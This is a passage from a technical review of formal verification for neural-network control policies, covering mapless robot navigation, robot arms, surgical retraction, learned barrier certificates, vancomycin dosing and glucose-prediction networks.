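The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation. The last column counts unanswered queries.

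| Property | Network copies | Usual time | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO | No answer (of 780) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 1 | seconds | 248 | 254 | 197 | 0 |
| Left collision | 1 | seconds | 259 | 255 | 196 | 0 |
| Right collision | 1 | seconds | 258 | 252 | 207 | 0 |
| Alternating loop | 2 | minutes | 260 | 145 | 214 | 1 |
| Full cycle to the left | 12 | hours | 56 | 5 | 26 | 233 |
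| Full cycle to the right | 12 | hours | 56 | 120 | 30 | 218 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one collision query. Another 26 failed a loop query, which left two, both trained with PPO.

Each query had a time limit of 12 hours, and 9.6% of all queries timed out. All of these were twelve-step queries, 29% of which timed out. For DDQN, more than half of the twelve-step queries timed out, so its figures for full cycles are minimums. Twelve copies of a network with 32 ReLUs were therefore close to the limit of what Marabou could handle in 2022.

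The policies also failed in different ways depending on the training algorithm. Those trained with Reinforce hardly ever circled to the left but often circled to the right, a bias that the success rate doesn't show. Policies trained with PPO had the fewest collision failures but were more prone to alternating loops than those trained with Reinforce.

More training could make a policy worse. Amir and colleagues found cases in which a policy had no full cycle at one stage of training but had one at a later stage. There were 21 such cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO. A developer who continues to train a policy after verifying it therefore has to verify it again.

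### Choosing between policies that score alike

These results let Amir and colleagues choose among policies that had looked equally good. They discarded every policy with a violation, then compared how cautious the remaining two were. For each, they used Marabou to check whether the policy ever moves forward when an obstacle is straight ahead at a given distance, and used binary search to find the shortest distance at which it does. One policy moved forward with an obstacle just over 42 cm away, while the other never did so with an obstacle closer than 88 cm, which is most of the sensor's range. They preferred the less cautious policy because a very cautious robot takes detours and may never reach a goal near an obstacle.

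A filter based on gradient search, which takes less computation, would have missed many of the faults. When the researchers looked for collisions this way, they found 1,421 violations, while Marabou found 2,126. The gradient search had only one starting point per query and 40 steps, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. More starting points would probably have narrowed the gap, but gradient search can never prove that a policy has no violations, and filtering requires that proof.

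The researchers then ran policies on a real Turtlebot and report that those Marabou had flagged did collide or get stuck in loops. They do not say how many policies they tested or how many runs they did, so the trials show that such faults can occur on a physical robot but not how often.

### What a passed query leaves open

The counterexamples in this study are stronger evidence than the proofs. Marabou counted a collision only if the "forward" output beat the others by a set margin, which was meant to make the comparison of the three algorithms fair, according to an appendix. For each algorithm, the researchers measured the winning output's lead in about 4,000 ordinary decisions and set the margin so that 75% of the leads were smaller. But the robot makes the move with the largest output, however small the lead. A policy could therefore pass even if it would drive the robot into an obstacle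 with a normal lead. For loops, the researchers divided the margin by the number of steps, which makes it smaller but doesn't remove it.

One advantage of the margin is that a counterexample with a large lead is more likely to persist under sensor noise, so a flagged policy is more likely to fail on the real robot too. This suits a filter meant to reject bad policies. But because of the margin, nobody has proved that the two policies that passed are free of one-step collisions, even in ideal arithmetic.

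If the margin were zero, would a policy that passes all three collision queries be safe for a whole journey? Extending a guarantee from one move to many is unusually simple for this robot. It turns on the spot and has almost no momentum, so only a forward move can make it hit a fixed obstacle. If the policy never moved the robot forward into an obstacle from any position, the robot would never collide with one, by the same kind of induction as in the cruise-control proof.

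But the three queries don't cover every dangerous position. Each covers only positions where a single reading is close and the other six are at least 0.2 m. If a flat wall is 0.19 m straight ahead, the forward reading is above 0.185 m, so no query rules out a forward move. After that move, the wall is 0.14 m away and the beams on either side of the forward one read about 0.16 m, so the new position is also outside all three queries. The proofs therefore don't rule out the robot moving forward again and hitting the wall.

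The sensors can also miss a thin obstacle such as a chair leg, because neighbouring beams are about 10 cm apart at a distance of 20 cm. The queries assume that obstacles stay still, readings are exact and a turn is exactly 30°. Amir and colleagues name moving objects as future work. Two of the training algorithms produce policies that choose moves at random according to learned probabilities, but the researchers verified a version that always makes the most likely move.

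A one-step proof is even less useful for a robot that can't stop at once, because a move that looks harmless can make a later crash unavoidable, as in the cruise-control example. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that small errors can accumulate over a long run even if every single decision is robust. Proving a whole journey safe requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each move, which mapless navigation deliberately omits. One early study had such a model and verified the closed loop of a simulated flying robot with lidar, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). However, it had to divide the environment into a finite number of cells, and that number grows very rapidly in larger settings.

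### When every policy fails

Filtering doesn't help if no policy passes. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train more than 250 policies for each of two tasks, mapless navigation and Particle World, in which an agent crosses a flat space with obstacles. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe over its entire input range. The five best policies for Particle World had no collisions in 100 random trials, but verification found a collision for each of them. In further runs, these five policies collided at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%, which 100 trials can easily miss.

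One remedy is a shield, which checks each move and replaces unsafe ones, like the monitor in the cruise-control study. In Particle World, the shield prevented all collisions. It replaced only 5–11% of moves, but checking every one added a computing overhead of 31 to 40 times.

Corsi and colleagues use exact verification to find where the robot can run without the shield. A tool called ε-ProVe divides the input range into regions and draws random samples from each. If no sample breaks the rule, it labels the region safe, though the samples may have missed a violation. Marabou then checks each of these regions exactly, and any region with a counterexample is relabeled unsafe. The robot runs the shield only outside the regions that Marabou has proved safe, so the proofs are useful even though the policy as a whole fails verification.

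*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Mapless Navigation* (2023) also uses a verification method that returns regions instead of a single verdict. Researchers used it to check trained policies against five hand-written safety properties and find all the states in which a policy violates them.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions need far larger networks, which no exact verifier can handle. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the policy in two. A large network turns the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from safety sensors, such as lidar distances, and chooses the robot's move. The researchers verify only the small network and require the property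 to hold for every possible list, so any proof holds however badly the large network misreads the scene. The large network ends in tanh, which keeps the numbers in range, so no monitor has to check them, unlike in the Audi study.

The small network is about the size Marabou can handle, but the researchers used ε-ProVe on its own, so their guarantee is statistical. They report no safety violations in three simulated settings when a shield covers the remaining regions. They also moved the indoor policy to a physical Stretch robot without retraining.

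### Bounding continuous moves with POLAR

The Turtlebot policies choose among three fixed moves, but many robots set continuous forward and turning speeds. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy of this kind. The policy has 26 inputs, including 20 lidar distances, and its hidden layers are only 26 units wide to keep verification feasible.

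During training, the robot receives a penalty for each step it spends within half a metre of an obstacle. Most methods limit the average penalty. He et al. limit the average over the worst 10% of runs, which keeps many harmless runs from offsetting a few very dangerous ones.

After training, a tool called POLAR bounds what the policy can do if each input is off by up to 0.01. POLAR represents each unit's value as a polynomial in the input errors plus a small interval for the remainder. This preserves dependencies between the units' values that plain interval arithmetic loses. POLAR is sound but incomplete, so its bounds on the two speeds hold but may be loose.

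The next step is weaker. The researchers take the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, simulate the nine combinations for one time step, and call the state safe if none of them hits an obstacle. An untested combination could still hit one, and the researchers state that this check is a sampled test, not a proof of safety in the closed loop. Their safety rate is the share of states along recorded routes that pass the check.

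The new policy had a safety rate of 99.1%, the highest of the seven methods compared, and reached the goal in 98.3% of simulated runs. POLAR took 2.5 seconds per state on ten processor threads, or nearly four minutes per route. Marabou also took only seconds per one-step query, but each of its results covered every reading in a wide range, while each POLAR result covered only a small neighbourhood of one recorded state.

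He and colleagues argue that the safety rate shows risks that average cost misses. A rival method had a lower average cost than theirs (1.17 against 1.52) but a lower safety rate (97.4%). However, the rival also collided in more runs (4.0% against 1.7%), so counting collisions would have ranked the two methods the same way. The safety rate can also be misleading. A policy trained without any safety constraint had the second-highest safety rate (98.4%) but collided in 15% of its runs.

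The share of safe steps is a poor measure of a journey's safety because most of a journey is harmless even if it ends in a crash. In the new policy's failed runs, 94.4% of the states still passed the check. In 500 trials on a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, the collision rate was 8.0%, up from 1.7% in simulation, while the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%.

### How common exact verification is

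A minority of the tools for verifying learned policies are exact. Marzari and colleagues list only three methods as sound and complete without conditions: the solvers Marabou and NeuralSAT, and a method that enumerates all unsafe inputs. They classify all three as one-step methods because checking several steps requires the user to chain copies of the network by hand, as Amir and colleagues did. Four others, including α,β-CROWN, are complete only in some configurations, such as with exhaustive case splitting. In the survey's comparison on small control tasks, methods based on bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers with the number of instances. There is no standard benchmark for properties over several steps.

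In their survey of robotics, Manganaris and colleagues report a similar situation, with much of the recent work computing approximate sets of reachable states. Other groups learn safety certificates, monitor the robot while it runs, or only search for failures. Methods that push sets of states through the network and the robot model have mostly succeeded in small simulated settings, such as simplified cars and quadrotors. Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to accept somewhat weaker guarantees than today's in return for larger networks and fewer assumptions, which would make exact verification even rarer.

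Amir and colleagues reached the second level of use because they rejected 778 policies based on the results. They also reached the third, a hardware prototype, although their reported Turtlebot runs mainly used policies that had failed. The Stretch and Jackal robots are also hardware prototypes, but their guarantees came from statistical and incomplete methods. All of these robots ran in research trials, and none of the studies describes a customer using a robot with a verified policy.

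## What has been verified about robot arms, surgical robots and learned safety certificates?

A robot arm stands in one place and measures its own joint angles, so an engineer can write a safety rule for it without describing the surroundings. For example, a joint that has reached the end of its range must not turn further. Trained policies can break even simple rules like this in some states. If nearly every policy fails, as happened with the mobile robots, a yes-or-no verdict doesn't help a developer choose between them. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used their tool ProVe to compute what they call the violation rate, the share of the input range that breaks a rule.

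### How ProVe divides the input range

As in the Turtlebot policies, the largest output determines the move, so a rule such as "never turn this joint left here" means the "left" output must stay below at least one other output. ProVe bounds every output with interval arithmetic and compares the ranges. If the ranges overlap, it cuts the input range in half and repeats the check on each half.

Suppose the "left" output is x and the "right" output is x + 0.3, with x between 0 and 1. "Left" is always lower, but the two output ranges, 0 to 1 and 0.3 to 1.3, overlap. If the range of x is split into four equal pieces, the outputs no longer overlap within any piece. In the lowest piece, "left" is at most 0.25 and "right" is at least 0.3. A verifier that bounds the difference between the outputs doesn't need to split the range, because the difference is always 0.3. Corsi and colleagues concede that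 other tools can do this if the user modifies the network. They preferred plain intervals because a graphics processor can bound many pieces at once.

Real networks need many more cuts. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) give an example in which an output varied by about 0.0091 over the whole input range. Neurify, a bound propagation tool, could only prove that the variation was at most 11. Their method at the time estimated 0.0063 from 20 random samples, which is closer but below the true variation, so it is not a valid upper bound. ProVe replaced the samples with valid bounds.

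ProVe calculates the violation rate by adding up the sizes of the pieces that break the rule and dividing by the size of the whole range. It could keep cutting forever along the border between good and bad inputs, so the user sets a smallest step, ε. In the published formulas, cutting the range from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01 produces one piece from 0 to 0.49 and another from 0.51 to 1. ProVe doesn't check the values between 0.49 and 0.51, so a violation rate of zero is not quite a proof for the continuous range.

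### The Panda arm

The researchers trained policies for the Panda, a commercial robot arm. The network has nine inputs, six for joint angles and three for the target's position. Each of its 12 outputs turns one of the six joints by 2° in one direction. In the 2020 paper, the network for this kind of task had two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The network must satisfy 12 rules, one for each end of each joint's range, for every target and every position of the other joints.

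Policies with the same success rate had clearly different violation rates. Untrained policies looked safe because they hardly moved. Late in training, safety often got worse while the success rate stayed high. The researchers attributed this to policies learning shorter but riskier paths.

The published running times are for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. ProVe took 1,163 seconds for 15 properties and Neurify took 25,527, about 22 times as long. Neurify spent 19,352 of those seconds on one property. On the other 14 combined, ProVe was about 7.5 times faster, though it was slower on four of them.

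Corsi and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of failure in use. This holds only if the robot enters the bad states less often than their share of the range. An arm that works near the end of a joint's range all day may enter them much more often. The violation rate is still useful for ranking policies. Across six aircraft networks, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.2% to 0.7% as the violation rate fell from about 50% to 5%.

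The researchers also suggest storing the bad pieces in a list and checking at every step whether the arm is in one of them. With the low violation rates of their policies, searching the list takes less than 0.01 seconds, about as long as the arm needs for a 2° step. At a violation rate of 12%, the search would take 1.02 seconds, which is too slow. For joint limits, the controller can read the joint angle and block any move past the limit without using a list.

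### Counting violations

Counting all the counterexamples requires settling the whole input range, whereas a search for one can stop as soon as it finds it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that this counting is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers believe this is much harder than finding one solution.

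The exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in a box breaks the rule and whether any input satisfies it. The violation rate in the box is 0% if no input breaks the rule and 100% if none satisfies it. Otherwise, the method splits the box in half and repeats both checks on each half. In the worked example, which has two inputs, 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points break the rule, or 87.7%.

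The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs because the method has to follow the border between good and bad inputs. At a resolution of 0.01, a border typically passes through about 100 small boxes with two inputs, 100 million with five, and 10¹⁸ with ten. The table shows the effect on networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs.

| Inputs | Exact violation rate | Time | Estimated range | Time |
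|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13–57.5% | 34 min |
| 2 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21–69.1% | 45 min |
| 5 | no answer | 24 h | 8.42–13.2% | 122 min |
| 5 | no answer | 24 h | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
| 5 | no answer | 24 h | 91.73–96.23% | 121 min |
| 10 | no answer | 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |

Estimates thus replaced exact counting somewhere between two and five inputs, fewer than any robot policy described here uses. A method called CountingProVe produces the estimates. It cuts the input range so that about half of the sampled violations lie on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. After s cuts, it multiplies that count by 2ˢ to estimate the total for the whole range.

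Even if the cuts are uneven, each violating input survives a cut with probability one half, so the scaled count is right on average. The method then reduces the count slightly, repeats the process 350 times and keeps the lowest result. The probability that this lower bound is too high is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Counting the inputs that satisfy the rule gives the upper bound in the same way. Unlike a sound verifier's bounds, these can be wrong, but the probability of that has a known limit.

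### Lifting tissue off a kidney

In keyhole surgery on a kidney tumour, an instrument has to grasp the fat covering the kidney and lift it away. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to do this with a simulated arm of the da Vinci surgical robot. The policy receives the state of the gripper, the positions of the instrument and its target, and the distance between them, and it moves the instrument in half-millimetre steps.

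Eleven rules define a safe workspace, with separate limits for approaching the tumour and for lifting the fat. The workspace keeps the instrument away from the ribs and spine but allows contact with nearby soft tissue. The researchers trained one policy with a penalty for leaving the workspace or touching an organ, and another without it. They then computed violation rates by repeatedly splitting the input region and applying interval bounds, as in ProVe.

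The average violation rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. Both policies exposed the tumour about equally well, with average scores of 0.41 and 0.42. With the penalty, the rate was zero for nine of the eleven rules, but 9.4% for another and 24.4% for the limit on the side of the spine, one of the most dangerous directions. Pore and colleagues write that their analysis guarantees safety with high confidence, but the 24.4% rate means the verifier showed that the policy does not always obey that rule.

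Training a policy on only some of the safety rules could also shift violations to other rules. A policy trained on only three of the rules had no violations of them, but it broke another rule in 100% of the range checked. Halfway through training, the safer policy had an average violation rate of 39.31%, higher than that of the policy trained with no penalty.

In 1,000 simulated runs, the finished policy rarely reached a state in which it would break a rule. All the results come from simulation, but Pore and colleagues planned to test a real robot on artificial tissue later.

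### A second network as a safety certificate

All of these rules concern a single move. A safety certificate covers a whole run without following the system step by step. It is a function B, here a second neural network, that marks every state x where B(x) ≥ 0. The verifier has to prove two conditions:

- Every marked state is safe.
- Every marked state leads only to marked states: if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x′) ≥ 0, where x′ is the state one step later.

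If the system starts in a marked state, it stays safe forever, by induction. Control engineers call B a barrier function. The braking-distance formula in the cruise-control study served the same purpose, but researchers had to derive it by hand. A learned certificate is useful when nobody knows such a formula.

In a simple example, a pole's lean from upright doubles in each step, and a motor then takes off up to 1 degree. The pole is safe while it leans no more than 3 degrees. A lean of 2 degrees is safe at first, but it grows to 3 and then to 5 even if the motor takes off the full degree each time.

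The candidate B(x) = 2 − |x| marks all leans up to 2 degrees, which are all safe. But a lean of 2 degrees leads to one of 3, which B does not mark, so the verifier rejects this candidate. The candidate B(x) = 0.8 − |x| meets both conditions. From a lean of 0.8, the pole moves to 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and no smaller lean increases. Since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), each candidate is a network with two ReLUs.

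The proof depends on the motion assumed in the model. If the real pole's lean grows by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2, a lean of 0.8 becomes 1, then 1.5, 2.75 and 5.9, and the pole falls over even though the proof is correct for the model.

Many systems move continuously, so instead of checking a next step, the verifier must show that the motion never points outwards at the edge of the marked set. This depends on the slope of B, which is undefined where two linear pieces of a ReLU network meet. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test. For each linear piece on the edge, the verifier checks that w·f(x) ≥ 0, where w is the slope of that piece and f(x) is the direction and speed of the motion. If this fails, the system can leave the marked set, whereas earlier methods could reject valid certificates. The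 test also avoids checking the combinations in which pieces meet, which an earlier exact condition required.

### Certificates that verifiers have proved

The certificate closest to a robot arm is for a flexible-link manipulator, an arm that bends as it moves. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) reports that Z3, an SMT solver, verified it in 5.35 seconds. The certificate's network has eight inputs and two hidden layers of eight units. Only four of its 153 parameters were independent, and each query had at most five free variables, so the problem was much smaller than one would expect from the network's size.

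Lyapunov functions, which the microgrid study used too, also show that a system settles at its target. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, their value V falls steadily, so a state with V below some threshold cannot lead to one above it, and the system stays inside the marked set.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a specialised verifier for such networks. The verifier took 1,519 seconds on an 80-unit network, while α,β-CROWN had neither proved nor disproved anything on that network after two hours. On a 50-unit network for an oscillator with two state variables, α,β-CROWN proved one condition completely and another on seven of eight parts of the range before it timed out. α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped input ranges, so the researchers had to divide the problem for it, which may have disadvantaged it.

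Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that network size and the number of state variables both limit SMT solvers. They instead place linear bounds on the network, its slope and the system's motion, and split the range of states into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. Their method is sound but incomplete, and it handles larger networks than the SMT-based tools they compared it with. The annual verification competition also includes learned certificates in its cersyve and LSNC benchmark sets.

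Marzari and colleagues conclude in their survey that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The verifier no longer has to follow a long run, but it must check a second network and rely on a model of the system.

### Level of use

The Panda and surgical studies are at the first level, experiment only. In the study by Pore and colleagues, the improvement came from the penalty. They ran the verifier after training and state that it did not influence what the policy had learned.

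Learned certificates often reach the second level, because many training methods feed the verifier's counterexamples back to the network until a proof succeeds. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) used this procedure on a simulated system with two state variables. The procedure retrains the certificate and can leave the controller unchanged. None of these studies reports that a hospital or factory has used a robot with a verified policy or certificate.

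## What has been verified about networks that dose drugs or support diagnosis?

Exact verification has gone further with drug dosing than with diagnosis, because dosing resembles cruise control, while diagnosis is closer to recognising road signs. A dosing controller makes decisions at regular intervals, their effects come later, and a safety proof has to cover a treatment of any length. A diagnostic network receives hundreds or thousands of signal values, and nobody can write a formula for which signals show disease.

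### A safety condition for a single dose

Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, damages the kidneys if the dose is too high and leaves the infection untreated if it is too low. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose the dose. They proved that, in a simplified model of the body, the amount of the drug in the blood never exceeds the toxic limit, however many doses the network gives.

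The network outputs a dose every 12 hours. Its five inputs are the blood concentration of the drug, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and a ReLU at the output prevents negative doses.

The researchers use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed container. A swallowed dose D enters the blood at a rate set by a constant ka and leaves it at a rate set by another constant, ke. After t hours, the dose contributes a concentration of

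C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)),

where V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The contribution rises to a peak after ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) hours and then falls. The contributions of separate doses add up.

At the peak, the formula simplifies to (D/V)·e^(−ke·t), where t is the time of the peak. The peak is therefore a fixed multiple of the dose, k·D, and k depends only on the patient's constants. The safety condition, which the researchers call ψ, is

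c + k·f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c between 0 and C_safe,

where c is the concentration when the network makes its decision, f(c) is the dose it picks, and C_safe is the toxic limit. The exponentials affect only k, which is an ordinary number once the constants are known. What remains is a linear condition on the network's output, which Marabou can check.

Sirman and colleagues publish no values for the constants, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose ka is 0.2 per hour, ke is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 litres and the limit is 20 mg per litre. The concentration then peaks 6.9 hours after a dose, and k is 0.01, so every 100 mg adds 1 mg per litre at the peak. A patient with no vancomycin in the blood may receive up to 2,000 mg. Twelve hours after that dose, 16.8 mg per litre remains, so the next dose may be at most about 316 mg.

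If the network gives exactly those two doses, the concentration reaches only about 17 mg per litre after the second. The condition is conservative because it adds the new dose's peak to the present concentration, as if the concentration from the earlier dose stopped falling while that from the new dose rose.

### From one dose to any number

Marabou checks the condition for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and have a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. The proof still holds if a patient's temperature and white cell count change during treatment, as long as they stay within these ranges.

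The rest of the argument is a proof by induction in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose the concentration is below the limit when a dose is due. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time a dose takes to peak, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined concentration can only fall. By ψ, the new dose's peak is no larger than the gap between the current concentration and the limit. The concentration therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

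The cruise-control study by Teuber and colleagues also used one proof about the physical system and another about the network, but *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* reports that the researchers joined the two proofs by hand. In the vancomycin study, a specification language called Vehicle produces both the queries for Marabou and the statement for Rocq from a single text, which reduces the risk that the two proofs are about slightly different conditions.

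Two technical obstacles changed the condition passed to Marabou. First, the exponentials in k are generally irrational, so Vehicle can't represent them. The researchers supply a slightly lower and a slightly higher value for each one, and use Rocq to check that the true value lies between them. The cautious choice between the two values depends on whether ka or ke is larger. The study's explanation reverses these two cases, but its specification has them right.

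The other obstacle was that Marabou can handle "greater than or equal to" but not "greater than". To prove that the concentration is at most C_safe, a verifier looks for an input where it is greater than C_safe. Sirman and colleagues therefore required the concentration to stay strictly below C_safe, so that a counterexample is an input where it is at least C_safe. But no dose can meet that requirement if the patient's concentration is already exactly C_safe.

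They solved this by splitting the property in two. Up to 99% of the limit, the strict version of ψ must hold. In the last 1%, the network's dose must be below a tiny value, ε, and the system treats any dose below ε as zero. In the illustration, the second part would apply between 19.8 and 20 mg per litre. Rocq can prove that the two parts together imply the original condition.

### What the dosing proof leaves open

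Vehicle passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the conclusion. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this. They report no solving time, so the study shows that the check is possible but not how long it takes.

The published theorem has a small gap. Its total includes only the doses the network has given, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug influences the first dose. This should be easy to repair, because the same induction works for leftover drug whose level is already falling.

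The patient's constants matter more. They enter the condition when the user compiles the specification. One run of Marabou with the largest plausible k would be enough for all patients, because a dose that is safe for a large k is also safe for a smaller one, but this requires knowing how large k can be. If V in the illustration were 40 litres instead of 50, the permitted first dose of 2,000 mg would take the patient to 25 mg per litre, well above the limit, even though the proof would still be correct for the assumed patient.

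The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for most severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The researchers say their method applies to any oral drug, and it would be better suited to one that patients normally swallow. The ranges raise a similar problem because many healthy adults have white cell counts below 7,500, so a patient who recovers could leave the range that the proof covers. This never happens in the simulation, which cuts off any value outside its set limits.

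The condition does not require the treatment to work. A network that gave almost no vancomycin to anyone would meet it, and the infection would go untreated. The researchers used a simple dosing rule to generate about 2,400 decisions for 50 simulated patients over 24 days, and trained their network on 80% of these decisions. They state that they aimed to show that the method works and did not evaluate how well the network treats patients.

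A pump could also enforce ψ without any proof about the network. Before each dose, it could compute (C_safe − c)/k and reduce any larger dose to that amount. The Rocq theorem holds for every dosing rule that satisfies ψ, so it would hold for the capped network too. As with the cruise-control monitor, this makes a proof about the network less necessary, though verification could still show designers that the cap never has to intervene.

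### Does more insulin lower the predicted glucose?

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose every few minutes and controls an insulin pump. Injected insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working, so the system has to predict future glucose levels. It also can't remove insulin it has already delivered, and too much can lower glucose enough to cause a coma or death.

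Insulin lowers glucose, so Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, tested whether networks that predict glucose satisfy the property that, with everything else equal, more insulin never raises the predicted level. If a network violates this property, a controller that relies on it might give insulin to try to raise a patient's dangerously low glucose.

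Ordinary training data can teach a network the mistake that insulin raises glucose. Patients inject large doses before meals, and the meals then raise their glucose. Records of meals are unreliable, so the network usually doesn't receive them and may attribute the rise to the insulin. Kushner and colleagues removed sequences with a meal between the last input and the predicted time, but two of their three networks learned the mistake anyway. Meals just before the last input may have had the same effect, or the cause may be something else.

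Each network receives seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the last 30 minutes and predicts glucose an hour later. The first network (M1) has two layers of eight ReLUs. The second (M2) processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan had proposed this layout in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* for a controller that chooses insulin doses by mixed-integer optimisation. Wrong predictions are particularly dangerous in such a controller because the optimiser searches for the dose with the best predicted outcome.

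The third network (M3) has the same layout as M2, but its weights from insulin to the first layer cannot be positive, and the later weights on the same paths cannot be negative. As a result, more insulin cannot raise the output.

The researchers check this monotonicity property with two copies of the network that share every input except one insulin dose, which is up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. A MILP solver then maximizes the second prediction minus the first. If the maximum is zero or less, the property holds for that insulin input. The researchers repeat the check for the other six insulin inputs. The glucose readings can take any value from 40 to 400 mg/dL, provided neighbouring readings differ by at most 25.

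| Prediction method | Typical error (root mean square) | Predictions within 20% | Can more insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: two ordinary layers | 46 mg/dL | 63% | yes |
| M2: split first layer | 47 mg/dL | 62% | yes |
| M3: split, with limits on signs | 46 mg/dL | 61% | no (proved) |
| Assume glucose stays as it is | 56 mg/dL | 58% | no (ignores insulin) |

The three networks are about equally accurate, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the fault. The violations are also large. For M2, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL.

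The first counterexamples contained glucose patterns that patients rarely have, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the search with 10,800 glucose histories from real patients, varying only the insulin. The worst violations were nearly as large as before. In one history, the patient's glucose had fallen from 81 to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. M2 predicted it would be 181 an hour later, and adding 0.1 units of insulin 15 minutes earlier raised the prediction to 208.

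That history would not have appeared in the first search because its last two readings, 72 and 43, differ by 29, more than the researchers' limit on "reasonable" changes. The limit excluded a change that a sensor had recorded, so a proof within such limits would not have covered this patient.

Violations were smallest at high glucose and much larger at normal and low glucose, where extra insulin does the most harm. Only 6% of the training readings were low. The researchers also suggest that high readings are often followed by a correction dose without a meal, which makes the true effect of insulin clearer in the training data.

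Only M3 passed, and the solver wasn't needed to show it. Kushner and colleagues prove in a short lemma that the limits on M3's weights guarantee the property for all inputs. The exact search was valuable for the two networks that failed, because it measured how badly they failed and produced examples that a doctor can judge. The researchers conclude that such a guarantee is hard to get over a wide range of inputs unless the network's design enforces it.

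The property also holds for a predictor that ignores insulin altogether, as the last row of the table shows. M3 responds less to insulin than M1 and M2 do, and the proof does not show that its response is the right size. A controller that underestimates the effect of insulin could give too much of it.

The researchers don't report solving times, but each problem probably took little time, because two copies of M1 have only 32 ReLUs in total and the researchers solved thousands of these problems.

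### A safety case for an artificial pancreas

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to use verification as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. The case has two main claims, that the controller doses insulin safely if the glucose predictions are accurate and that the predictions are accurate enough. The study deals with the second.

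The network takes 36 inputs, covering an hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals, and predicts glucose at six points over the next 30 minutes. Its three layers contain 22 ReLUs. The data came from a simulator with 30 virtual patients. The researchers removed ten of them because their simulated glucose became negative. The typical error on test data was 3.03 mg/dL, below the required limit of 12.

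They then wrote eight requirements based on how the body works, such as a limit on how fast glucose can change and the rule that insulin lowers it. They could not check the requirement about exercise because their data contained none. For the others, they took input ranges from the data and thresholds from the medical literature. The network violated every requirement they checked.

Some of the failures may be due more to how the properties were written than to the network. The rule that insulin lowers glucose became a formula that requires predicted glucose to be below a fixed value at some point within 30 minutes of a large dose. Insulin often takes longer than that to act, so a good network could violate the formula. Two other requirements, one about the delay before insulin takes effect and one about when its concentration peaks, ended up with the same formula.

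Bagheri and colleagues next narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. They used the exact verifier nnenum and ran the same checks on a larger network with about 200 ReLUs. In the table, insulin and meal amounts are on the simulator's scale.

| Property | Past glucose (mg/dL) | 22 ReLUs | About 200 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose changes by at most 20 in 5 minutes | 130–180 | holds | holds (Marabou) |
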